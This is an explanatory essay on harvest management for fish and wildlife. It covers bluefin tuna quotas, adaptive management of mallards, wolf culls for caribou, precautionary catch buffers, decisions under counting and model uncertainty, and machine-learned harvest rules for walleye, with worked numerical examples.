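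The western quota will probably do the tuna little harm, since it is only 4% above the retuned rule's figure and there is good genetic evidence for a larger stock. An anglers' blog post, *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025), makes a similar point and argues that the process suffered more. It quotes the conservation group WWF, which blamed political pressure, and Harveststrategies.org, which objected that scientists had revised the rule before deciding whether circumstances were exceptional. With two sets of quotas to choose from, the commission's members could bargain again, and they debated ten formal proposals.

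In January 2026 the United States announced it would no longer count recreational catches towards its western quota. Canada, the European Union and Japan objected in replies published with ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026). The simulations had assumed that the quota covered all deaths from fishing, and Canada warned that leaving some out would invalidate the test results. Japan put the American recreational catch at 451 tonnes in 2024. If the quota were fully used and that catch were added to it, the western total would be about 3,530 tonnes, 38% more than the tested rule allowed.

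The commission did not expect to change its bluefin quotas at its November 2026 meeting, according to Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026). Its members have agreed that the quotas for 2029 to 2031 must strictly follow the rule, which scientists are due to review by 2028. The scientists could use the review to simulate countries that exceed their quotas by 20% or 40% every year, much as Wade simulated fisheries that recorded only half the animals they killed. The commission would then know how much excess fishing the rule can withstand.

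## Learning from the harvest itself

Simulation tests a harvest rule before anyone uses it. Once hunting or fishing begins, each season also tests the models behind the rule, because models that disagree about a population usually predict different numbers of survivors. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed this idea into adaptive management in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists assign each rival model a probability, or weight, and use each one to predict the next count under the chosen quota. They then give more weight to the models that predicted the count best before the manager chooses the next quota.

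### One year's evidence

Suppose two rival models describe a population of 100 animals. In the "productive" model, the population easily replaces the animals people take, and in the "fragile" model it doesn't. Each model starts with a weight of 50%, and counts vary around the correct model's prediction with a standard deviation of 10.

| Quota | Productive model predicts | Fragile model predicts | Count | New weight of productive model |
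|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 104 | 100 | 104 | 52% |
| High | 95 | 75 | 95 | 88% |

Scientists update the weights using Bayes' rule. They multiply each model's old weight by its likelihood, which is how probable the count was if that model is right, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−error²/200). After the high quota, the productive model's error is 0, which gives a likelihood of 1, and the fragile model's error is 20, which gives 0.135. The productive model's new weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135), or 88%.

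Managers can learn passively, by setting whichever quota looks best today and accepting whatever evidence follows, or actively, by choosing a quota partly for the evidence it will produce. Here the two models predict almost the same outcome under the low quota, so that quota would take about 25 years to provide as much evidence as the high quota provides in one year.

### Is the answer worth the risk?

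Suppose the high quota gains 10 a year if the productive model is right and loses 20 if the fragile one is. The low quota gains 6 either way. If the two models are equally likely, the high quota averages −5, so the low quota is better. A manager who knew in advance which model was right would gain 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. The value of information is therefore 8 minus 6, or 2 a year.

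| Weight of productive model | High quota, average | Low quota | Average if the manager knew | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | 6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | −5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 85% | 5.5 | 6 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 6 | 9.96 | 0.26 |

The high quota becomes the better choice once the weight on the productive model exceeds 87%. Information is most useful near that threshold and least useful when the weight is close to 0% or 100%, because it would rarely change the decision there.

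If the two models are equally likely, trying the high quota for a year lowers the average value from 6 to −5, a loss of 11. If the year's count identified the right model for certain, the resulting gain of 2 a year would make up that loss in less than six years. But a single count is noisy. Even if the productive model is right, the count will be high enough to justify switching only about half the time, and occasionally it will be that high when the fragile model is right. After allowing for both errors, the expected gain falls to about 0.7 a year, which would take about 16 years to make up the loss. If the high quota did permanent damage, the gains might never make up the loss.

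If the population instead lives in ten similar bays and the manager tries the high quota in only one, the loss falls to 1.1. The result still applies to all ten bays, so the gains outweigh the loss within two years. The English badger trial followed the same principle by culling in some areas and leaving others alone. These calculations also assume that one of the models is roughly right. In Boettiger's simulations, none of them was, and learning made the decisions worse.

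### Thirty years of mallards

The United States has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting rules since 1995. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the procedure. The service began with mallards because they make up much of the duck harvest and their numbers have usually been a good guide to those of other species.

Biologists disagreed about whether hunting deaths are additive or compensatory, and about whether crowding reduces breeding weakly or strongly. Combining the possible answers gave four models of mid-continent mallards, which breed mainly on the northern prairies. The service can't control exactly how many ducks hunters shoot, so it chooses among a few packages of rules. For the Atlantic Flyway, one of four migration routes used for setting rules, *Duck season regulatory alternatives* in the Code of Federal Regulations allows hunters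 3 ducks a day for 30 days in a restrictive season and 6 a day for 60 days in a liberal one.

For every combination of mallard numbers, prairie ponds and model weights, a computer finds the package that should give the largest total harvest over the long run. Ponds matter because mallards breed better in wet years. In 2024, with 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds, that package was a liberal season, in which hunters were expected to shoot about 11% of adult males.

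Over the years the weights moved strongly towards weak density dependence and less decisively towards additive mortality. Both changes favour caution, since they mean the population replaces its losses more slowly. Even so, the service has offered liberal seasons since the late 1990s, and the lack of variation has limited what it can learn. Suppose 62% of adults survive a year in which hunters shoot 11%. If hunting deaths are additive, 70% would survive without hunting, because 0.70 × 0.89 is 0.62. If they are fully compensatory, 62% would survive even without hunting. Both models fit the usual seasons equally well, and only a much lighter or heavier season would clearly distinguish them.

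In 2026 the survey found 5.9 million mallards, 26% below the long-term average, according to HuntingLife. In its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunter members, still expects liberal seasons in all flyways for 2027–28. Its panellists said the data show that water and habitat affect yearly changes in duck numbers far more than hunting does. That is plausible, but hunting that hardly varies from year to year could lower average duck numbers without explaining much of the yearly change.

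The best defence of the steady rules is that knowing which model is right would barely improve the decision if a liberal season is the best choice under every model. That knowledge would matter if mallards grew scarce and the best rules differed from model to model. The service would then have to rely on models it had tested mostly under liberal seasons.

The states also influence the rules. In 2003 the flyway councils, which represent state wildlife agencies, asked the service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards, and it agreed. In 2008 the service removed Alaskan birds from this stock. Subtracting them from the threshold gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed that closures would then become 70% more frequent, so the service chose 4.75 million. How often closures are acceptable depends on the objectives of management and cannot be determined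 by updating the models.

### When every model is wrong

Bayes' rule compares models only with one another. Suppose the invented population falls to 50 after the high quota, although the productive model predicted 95 and the fragile one 75. The fragile model's weight rises from 50% to 99.9%, even though a count that low had less than a 1% chance under that model. The manager should therefore doubt both models, despite the fragile model's high weight.

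Single-loop learning means adjusting the weights given to the models in a set, while double-loop learning means asking whether the whole set is wrong, and sometimes whether the objectives and options are wrong too. A simple safeguard is to compare every count with the range that each model predicted, and to reconsider the set if the counts keep falling outside all the ranges.

The mallard programme did this in 2002. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service found that its models had overstated the yearly growth of mid-continent mallards by about 11% (*Adaptive Harvest Management*, 2002). With an error of that size, a population expected to stay at 7 million would fall to about 6.3 million. Shifting weight among the models could not have removed a bias they shared, so the service corrected the models and changed how it updated the weights.

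In 2018 the service stopped basing the Atlantic Flyway's general season on eastern mallards and began using four other kinds of duck. By 2024 it had replaced the four mid-continent models with a single integrated population model, which combines several kinds of data and estimates how strongly hunting affects survival. The new model allows for partial compensation, which is more realistic than choosing between extremes. But the service now relies on one model structure, so it needs other ways to detect errors in it.

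In June 2026 the service published a rule, *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting*, that replaces the yearly regulations with a memorandum every three years. Biologists still survey the birds and the service still makes decisions about the harvest every year.

### Wolves and caribou

Adaptive management is harder when the population is close to disappearing. In western Canada, logging replaces old forest with young growth that feeds moose and deer. The moose and deer support more wolves, which also kill woodland caribou. Old forest takes decades to grow back, so governments have killed wolves to keep the remaining herds alive.

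Serrouya, Seip and colleagues (2019), in *Saving endangered species using adaptive management*, compared 18 caribou herds. Governments had killed wolves in the ranges of six herds and reduced moose in the ranges of four. One herd had received caribou from elsewhere. Another had both a wolf cull and maternity pens, where pregnant females give birth behind fences. The other six had no treatment. The team measured how each herd's growth rate changed and concluded that wolf culls worked, especially when combined with pens. British Columbia's government cited the study to justify a new cull that killed 463 wolves, according to an article republished by the Timber Wolf Information Network.

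In 2020 Lee Harding, the statistician Viktoria Wagner and others published a reanalysis, objecting that the study had omitted a null model, in which herds' growth rates change for reasons unrelated to treatment or habitat. They added one and compared the models on a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The null model scored about as well as the models with treatments, and a model based only on the type of caribou scored best. They also pointed out that the study had left out 24 herds, including one that declined sharply during or after a wolf cull.

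The type of caribou matters because wolves cause only 5–10% of confirmed deaths among deep-snow caribou, which eat lichen from old trees, compared with 50–55% in other mountain herds. But five of the six herds with wolf culls alone were central mountain caribou, and only one untreated herd was. Because type and treatment overlapped so much, a model based on type can score well by capturing the effect of the cull. The reanalysis showed that the original comparison was weak evidence for culling, but it did not show that culling had failed.

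Lamb, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest reply in *Effectiveness of population-based recovery actions for threatened southern mountain caribou*. They combined counts, calf surveys and records from 1,583 collared animals to follow 40 herds from 1973 to 2023. The table shows how yearly growth rates changed after each recovery action.

| Action | Change in growth rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
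| Wolf cull | +0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Wolf cull and maternity pens | +0.16 | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Wolf cull and feeding (one herd) | +0.14 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Moose reduction | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.01 |

A hypothetical herd of 50 caribou with a growth rate of −0.05 would shrink to 30 after ten years. If the growth rate rose by 0.08, the herd would grow to 67 instead. With a gain of 0.02, the lower end of the range, it would still shrink to 37.

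Lamb and colleagues estimated that about 1,550 more caribou were alive in 2023 than there would have been without any of the recovery actions. Governments had removed 1,986 wolves. The estimate assumes that births and deaths would otherwise have stayed at their average for the ten years before treatment. This could exaggerate the benefit, because governments tend to intervene when a herd is doing badly, and some herds would have improved by chance. But a comparison of treated herds with untreated ones of the same type over the same years showed similar or slightly larger effects.

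The evidence that killing wolves helps caribou is much stronger now than it was in 2019, but two doubts remain. All ten people who wrote the 2019 study also worked on the new one, so it is not an independent check. The benefit is also uncertain for the southern group, the deep-snow caribou. The new study's estimate for them was 0.04 lower than for the central group, with a range from 0.14 lower to 0.07 higher, which is wide enough to include no benefit for deep-snow herds.

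The poor average for moose reduction is also hard to interpret because hunters killed too few moose in one area, and another herd had only about 30 caribou when the reduction began. Moose fell by more than 70% in the Columbia North herd's range, and the herd stopped declining. *Experimental moose reduction lowers wolf density and stops decline of endangered caribou* reports that a large herd used for comparison declined sharply.

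Robert Serrouya called predator reduction a "Band-Aid" in the University of Alberta's *Immediate population management needed to save remaining caribou herds, study shows* (2019). In *Efficacy and ethics of intensive predator management to save endangered caribou*, Johnson (2022) accepts that there is evidence that it works as a stopgap but questions whether it contributes to long-term recovery. Johnson also warns against confusing whether culls work with whether they are ethical.

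A further problem for double-loop learning is that the experiments compared ways to protect or feed caribou but could not test habitat restoration, because nobody had restored enough forest. Lamb and colleagues cite estimates from northern British Columbia that each additional caribou costs $25,000 to $55,000 through wolf culls and $531,000 to $4.4 million through habitat restoration. Governments have therefore gathered evidence mainly about the cheaper measures, while habitat loss continues in most ranges. Without restoration, they would have to keep killing wolves indefinitely.

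### Why managers seldom experiment

Walters concluded in 2007 that most attempts at adaptive management had failed, usually because no experiment ever began. One reason is the cost of monitoring. Even the yearly mallard survey, which covers much of a continent, stopped in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Most caribou herds had no population data before the 1990s. In most areas nobody knows how many wolves there are, so scientists can't tell what share a cull removed.

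Officials also have reason to fear deliberate risks. If a minister raises a quota as an experiment and the stock collapses, the minister will clearly be to blame, whereas a slow decline under the usual quota is easier to attribute to the weather. With endangered animals, the risk may be that a herd left untreated for comparison disappears. Where a government plans to treat every herd but can't start everywhere at once, it could choose the order at random and use the herds still waiting as a fair comparison.

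Slow-growing populations take the longest to study. Suppose one model predicts that a whale stock will grow by 1% a year and another predicts 3%, and each survey has an error of 20%. After ten years the two predictions differ by about 22%, little more than the error in a single survey. A manager may need several surveys over decades to learn which model is more accurate, and by then the sea may have changed enough to make both out of date.

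## Setting quotas when the count and the model are uncertain

A manager who may wait decades to learn which model is right still has to set a quota every year. Under the precautionary principle, managers should set lower quotas when they know less. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain. In the United States, a 2006 law requires scientific advisers to allow for uncertainty when they recommend catches, according to Ralston and Punt in *Some aspects of scientific uncertainty in west coast stock assessments*. But some well-known mathematical work on harvesting suggests that uncertainty shouldn't change the best policy, or even that a manager who is less sure of the count should sometimes allow a larger catch.

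### A buffer against overfishing

US scientists start by estimating the overfishing limit, usually by multiplying the estimated stock by the MSY harvest rate. They assume that the true limit is equally likely to lie above or below this estimate, and that an estimate of twice the true limit is as likely as one of half. Managers choose the chance of overfishing they will accept, and a formula gives the catch limit:

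catch limit = estimated overfishing limit × exp(zσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error on a logarithmic scale, and z is the point on a standard normal curve that has the accepted chance below it. For a 40% chance, z is −0.253. If σ is 0.5, the multiplier is exp(−0.127), or 0.88, so an estimated overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes gives a catch limit of about 880 tonnes.

| Accepted chance of overfishing | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
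|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 45% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| 40% | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 30% | 77% | 59% | 35% |

Poor data can therefore reduce the catch a fishery is allowed. In the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), Pacific cod has an overfishing limit of 3,200 tonnes and a catch limit of 1,926 tonnes before any further reductions. The catch limit is 60% of the overfishing limit, which matches a σ of 2 and an accepted 40% chance of overfishing. For sablefish, which is better studied, the catch limit is 93.5% of the overfishing limit.

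The accepted chance of overfishing is a policy choice that differs by region. The Pacific council allows at most 45%, while the council for Alaskan waters allows up to 49%. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) lists a default of 30% for one class of stocks with incomplete assessments.

Since 2021 the Pacific council has also raised σ as assessments grow older. The National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Joint Report on Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management* (2025) responds to complaints from a fishing industry that considers itself in crisis. Between 2020 and 2025, the catch limits for canary rockfish and shortspine thornyhead fell by 58% and 68%, partly because σ rose and partly because of new assessments. One option in the report would raise the maximum accepted chance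 from 45% to 49.9%, which would shrink the buffer from 6% to about 0.1% when σ is 0.5.

A smaller buffer would help most where boats must stop fishing for a plentiful species because they have reached the limit for a scarce one that swims with it. It would not help every fishery, because boats already leave many quotas unfilled. Since 2017 they have caught less than a quarter of the limit for about 40% of the managed stocks.

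### What the 0.5 leaves out

The default σ comes from comparing different assessments of the same stocks. In *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, Ralston, Punt and colleagues used variation in estimates of past biomass to represent errors in the models, as *Estimating among assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) explains. They estimated σ at 0.36. Later research measured variation in the overfishing limits themselves, and the default is now 0.5.

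This method measures how much assessments differ, so it misses any error they share, such as a wrong value for natural mortality. The figure also leaves out catches above the limit and later changes in the stock's productivity.

The formula also assumes that the estimates are unbiased. Edgar and colleagues found an average overstatement of 11.5% for relative stock size. If the estimates are typically too high by that much, a buffer designed for a 40% chance of overfishing gives a chance of about 49%. Satterthwaite warned that repeating only the pessimistic assessments could undermine these probabilities in the same way.

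Even without bias, the accepted chance of overfishing does not limit how severe it may be. With σ at 0.5, a 40% chance of exceeding the true limit includes a 5% chance of catching more than twice that limit. The estimated overfishing limit for sablefish fell 62%, from 39,085 tonnes in 2025 to a draft figure of 14,935 tonnes for 2027, and the limits for English sole and widow rockfish fell by about as much. Some of these falls may reflect real declines, but a buffer of about 6% gives little protection if most of the change comes from correcting an error.

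### Why random growth may not matter

Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, proved that under certain conditions a manager should leave the same number of fish whether growth is random or not. Suppose boats leave s fish, which grow on average to G(s), and chance multiplies that number by a factor z that averages 1. The next year the manager counts zG(s) fish and lets boats take everything above s. The average catch is G(s) − s, which is the surplus at s. This average doesn't depend on how widely z varies, so the best s is still the one with the largest surplus.

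The invented stock with r = 0.4 and K = 100 grows from 50 to 60 fish in an average year. If it grows to 54 in half the years and 66 in the other half, the catches that return it to 50 are 4 and 16, which still average 10.

The proof requires exact counts and boats that catch exactly the quota. Each extra fish must be worth the same in a large catch as in a small one, which is rarely true for factories and crews that need a steady income. Even a bad year must bring the stock back above the escapement. If the escapement were 50 fish and a bad year brought only 40, the manager could not add the missing 10, and the simple calculation would fail.

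### Why poor counts seemed to justify larger catches

The mathematician Colin Clark and his colleague Geoffrey Kirkwood objected that managers almost never know a fish stock accurately. In *On uncertain renewable resource stocks* (1986), they worked out the best quotas for a manager who is unsure of the current stock, and found that this manager should open the fishery at a lower expected stock than one with exact counts. To make the problem solvable, they assumed that the manager learns the exact number of survivors at the end of every season. That assumption excludes counting errors that build up over several years, which do the most harm.

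*Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty* (Sethi, Costello and colleagues, 2004) dropped that assumption and added errors in carrying out the quota. Its simulated stock had a carrying capacity of 100 and grew more than twice as fast as the invented one. With exact counts, the manager should close the fishery when the stock is below about 47.5. When counts could be up to 50% too high or too low, the best threshold fell to about 30, and the best quota was roughly 70% of the count above that threshold. A count of 60 therefore led to a quota of about 21, compared with 12.5 under the exact-count rule.

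The reasoning is that a count of 45 could come from a stock anywhere between 30 and 90, and closing the fishery would waste a large catch if the stock were really 90. The team's way of representing errors also lowers the threshold. If the count is the true stock multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1.5, a count of 45 corresponds to an average stock of about 49, which is above the exact-count threshold. Sethi and colleagues thought the threshold would probably fall even without this effect.

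At very high counts, their policy leaves more fish than the exact-count rule does. It did much better than the best fixed escapement when every kind of error was large. The table gives the value of the catches over 50 years and the chance that the stock dies out in that time.

| Size of errors | Best flexible policy | Best fixed escapement |
|---|---|---|
| All up to 10% | 502, no extinctions | 502, no extinctions |
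| Counts up to 50%, the rest up to 10% | 439, no extinctions | 417, 2% die out |
| Growth, counts and catches all up to 50% | 433, no extinctions | 306, 57% die out |

The main weakness of this result is that it assumes the manager uses only the latest count. Sethi and colleagues made this assumption partly to keep their results comparable with Reed's and partly because the full problem was too complicated. They recognised that a manager who also used past counts could do better.

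### Using past counts

Memarzadeh and Boettiger give an example of why past counts matter. Suppose four yearly counts are 51, 54, 49 and 51, and the fifth is 75. A manager with a fixed escapement of 50 would set quotas of 1, 4, 0, 1 and 25. But after four counts near 50, a count of 75 is more likely to be an overestimate than a real jump.

Their alternative treats the true stock as hidden. The manager keeps a probability distribution over possible stock sizes, called a belief, and updates it every year:

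- The manager uses the growth model to predict how the stock will change after the catch, which widens the belief.
- The new count then narrows it through Bayes' rule. A count far from the prediction moves the belief only part of the way.
- The manager chooses the quota with the best expected long-term result, allowing for all the stocks, counts and quotas that might follow.

Suppose the manager expects a stock of 52 with a standard deviation of 4, and the survey has a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over its squared standard deviation, so a count of 75 raises the estimate only to about 55. If the manager wants to leave 50, the quota is then about 5, instead of the 25 implied by the count alone.

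Mathematicians call this a partially observed Markov decision process. "Markov" means that next year's stock depends only on this year's stock, this year's catch and chance. The number of possible futures is enormous, but Memarzadeh and Boettiger made the calculation practical with an algorithm from robotics, where machines also have to act on imperfect measurements.

The method was compared with other rules in 100 simulations for each level of counting error, with random growth throughout. When counts were exact, it matched the fixed escapement. With errors of 10% and 15%, it kept the stock near its most productive size and produced the most valuable catches. Under the fixed escapement, many of the simulated stocks died out at 15% error because a run of overestimates led to huge quotas. Overestimates are therefore more dangerous than underestimates, which only postpone some of the catch.

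Even with exact counts, random variation in growth drove the average stock below its most productive size when boats fished at 80% of the MSY rate. Results were worse at the full MSY rate. Under the 80% rule, these declines hardly affected the value of the catches, because collapses took a long time and the calculation gave little weight to the distant future.

The results largely resolve the paradox in favour of caution. If the latest count agrees with the manager's belief about the stock's size, the best quota is about the same as with exact counts or slightly smaller. It is larger only if earlier evidence suggests that the stock is bigger than the latest count. Managers also don't need to know the exact size of the counting error. A simulated manager who assumed a 15% error when the counts were perfect did almost as well as possible.

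Memarzadeh and Boettiger also worked out what each rule would have recommended for two real stocks, assuming a 10% counting error. As Argentine hake declined, fixed escapement and the new method both recommended closing the fishery, while the 80% rule allowed reduced fishing. When the estimated stock rose slightly in 1995, fixed escapement immediately allowed more fishing, while the new method responded more cautiously. For European plaice, the new method followed fixed escapement's cuts but did not double the quota in the mid-1980s as fixed escapement did. Actual catches nearly always exceeded all three recommendations. The comparison does not show how either stock would have responded to the rules.

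In the simulations, every manager knew the true growth equation, so the results cover errors in the count but not in the model. A manager with a wrong model may mistake a real collapse for a bad survey. In the example above, a count of 30 would lower the manager's belief only to about 49. That is sensible if stocks never fall so fast, but a serious mistake if the stock has really dropped to 30. Northern cod really had declined when the 1991 survey found about half as much fish as the year before.

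### Choosing without probabilities

When managers are unsure which model is right, they may be unable to assign meaningful probabilities to the competing models. Several decision rules don't require these probabilities. The table shows the long-run catch from the invented stock if boats take a constant share of it and the true growth rate r is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

| Share taken each year | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | Largest regret |
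|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A manager who trusts an estimate of 0.4 for the growth rate r will take 20%. One who wants the best result in the worst case will take 10%, which always yields at least 5. Minimax regret is a compromise between these two approaches. The regret of a choice is how far its catch falls short of the best catch available at the same growth rate. If r is 0.2, taking 20% yields nothing when 10% would have yielded 5, so the regret is 5. The manager finds the largest regret in each row and picks the row where that figure is smallest, here 15%.

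This choice depends on which possibilities the manager includes. Without the column for 0.4, taking 10% would become the best choice, because its largest regret would be 0.8. A far-fetched possibility can therefore change the quota as much as a likely one.

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. The manager works out how wrong the estimate could be before each choice falls short of that minimum, then picks the choice that can withstand the largest error. With an estimate of 0.4, the choice depends on the catch the manager requires.

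| Required catch | Lowest r if boats take 10% | If they take 15% | If they take 20% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 10% |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 15% |
| 9 | cannot reach 9 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 20% |

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that this method tests only values near the estimate. Ben-Haim intended it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess and the true value may be far from it. The last row shows the danger. Taking 20% counts as the most robust choice because it still delivers the required catch at an r of 0.36 instead of 0.38. The analysis does not extend to an r of 0.2, at which taking 20% would destroy the stock but taking 15% would not.

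Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the neighbourhood has no fixed size. An analyst widens it until each choice fails, and can repeat the exercise for several required catches, as in the table. All three rows together show that taking 20% is the most fragile choice when the requirement is modest. This is a good answer for a manager who can lower the requirement, but it is much less help to one who has promised the industry a catch of 9.

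In this example, the ranking would be the same from any higher estimate of r, because slower growth is always worse. But when several things are uncertain at once, one quota may fail if surveys count too many fish and another if natural mortality is higher than expected. The starting estimate then helps determine which quota seems closer to failing, so Sniedovich's objection is stronger.

A related method plans for the worst case but penalises models according to how far they depart from the best estimate. Yoshioka (2023), in *Optimal harvesting policy for biological resources with uncertain heterogeneity*, applied it to ayu, a popular river fish in Japan. It was uncertain how much growth varies from fish to fish, so the resulting harvest plan allows for fish that are lighter than the data suggest. The manager has to choose the size of the penalty. A heavy penalty keeps the analysis close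 to the best estimate, so, like info-gap theory, it can miss dangers that lie far from that estimate.

### Letting a computer search for the rule

The best harvest rule may be one that nobody has proposed. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for harvest rules for walleye, a freshwater fish. Anglers in Alberta catch walleye under a licence lottery, and managers there set catch limits for about 30 lakes. Walleye are hard to manage because most of the fish in a lake may have hatched in a single exceptional year.

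The team simulated a lake with fish in 20 age groups. Each year had a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The simulated manager saw only a survey of total biomass, with an error of about 10%, and, in some runs, the average weight of the fish.

The team started with Canada's default rule, which allows no fishing when the stock is small, a constant share of the stock to be caught when it is large, and a rising share in between. They tuned the rule's three numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. They also used reinforcement learning to train a neural network, a flexible formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. Training had the network set different catches in the simulated lake and gradually adjusted it towards those that led to better long-term scores.

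The rules had three goals: the largest total catch, a steady catch, and a catch in which only fish more than ten years old counted, as they might for trophy anglers. To score steadiness, the team raised each year's catch to the power of 0.6, so catches of 1 and 1 in two years score 2.0, while catches of 2 and 0 score only 1.5. The table gives average scores from 500 simulations of 1,000 years each, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

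| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Large fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian default | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Best constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Default rule after tuning | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network using biomass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network using biomass and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Tuning improved the default rule by about 10% for both total and steady catch. For total catch, that gain is about as large as the typical difference between simulated lakes, so it might not be visible in a single lake, but it is much too large to be chance when averaged over 500 simulations. The tuned rule for total catch began fishing at a smaller stock and took up to 63% of the fish when they were plentiful, whereas the default never took more than 13%. The neural networks did no better than the tuned rule on these two goals, so a manager would gain nothing from their extra complexity.

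Montealegre-Mora and colleagues had expected average weight to help with every goal, because it drops when a large group of young fish enters the lake. It helped only with the trophy goal, where the score was about 30% higher than under any other rule. The network's policy was to stop fishing after an exceptional year, let the young grow, and harvest a large share of them about 8 to 15 years later, in one case around 75%. Anglers might not accept the years without fishing.

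The search did not always find the best rule. The default rule works almost like a constant share when both of its stock thresholds are close to zero, so after tuning it should have scored at least as well as the constant share on every goal. On the trophy goal, however, it scored 89 and the constant share scored 96. Similarly, the network with average weight scored lower for steady catch than the network without it, although it could have matched that network by making no use of the extra input. Average weight may therefore be more useful than these scores suggest.

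With reinforcement learning, the manager doesn't have to choose the shape of the harvest rule but still has to choose a model. The network needed 6 million simulated years of training, far more than a real lake could provide. The team then tested every rule in the same simulated lake used for training, with the same chance of exceptional years and the same survey error. If such years became rarer in a real lake, the network might keep harvests low for the sake of large fish that never appeared. Managers would need to test any of these rules in simulated lakes with different conditions before using it.
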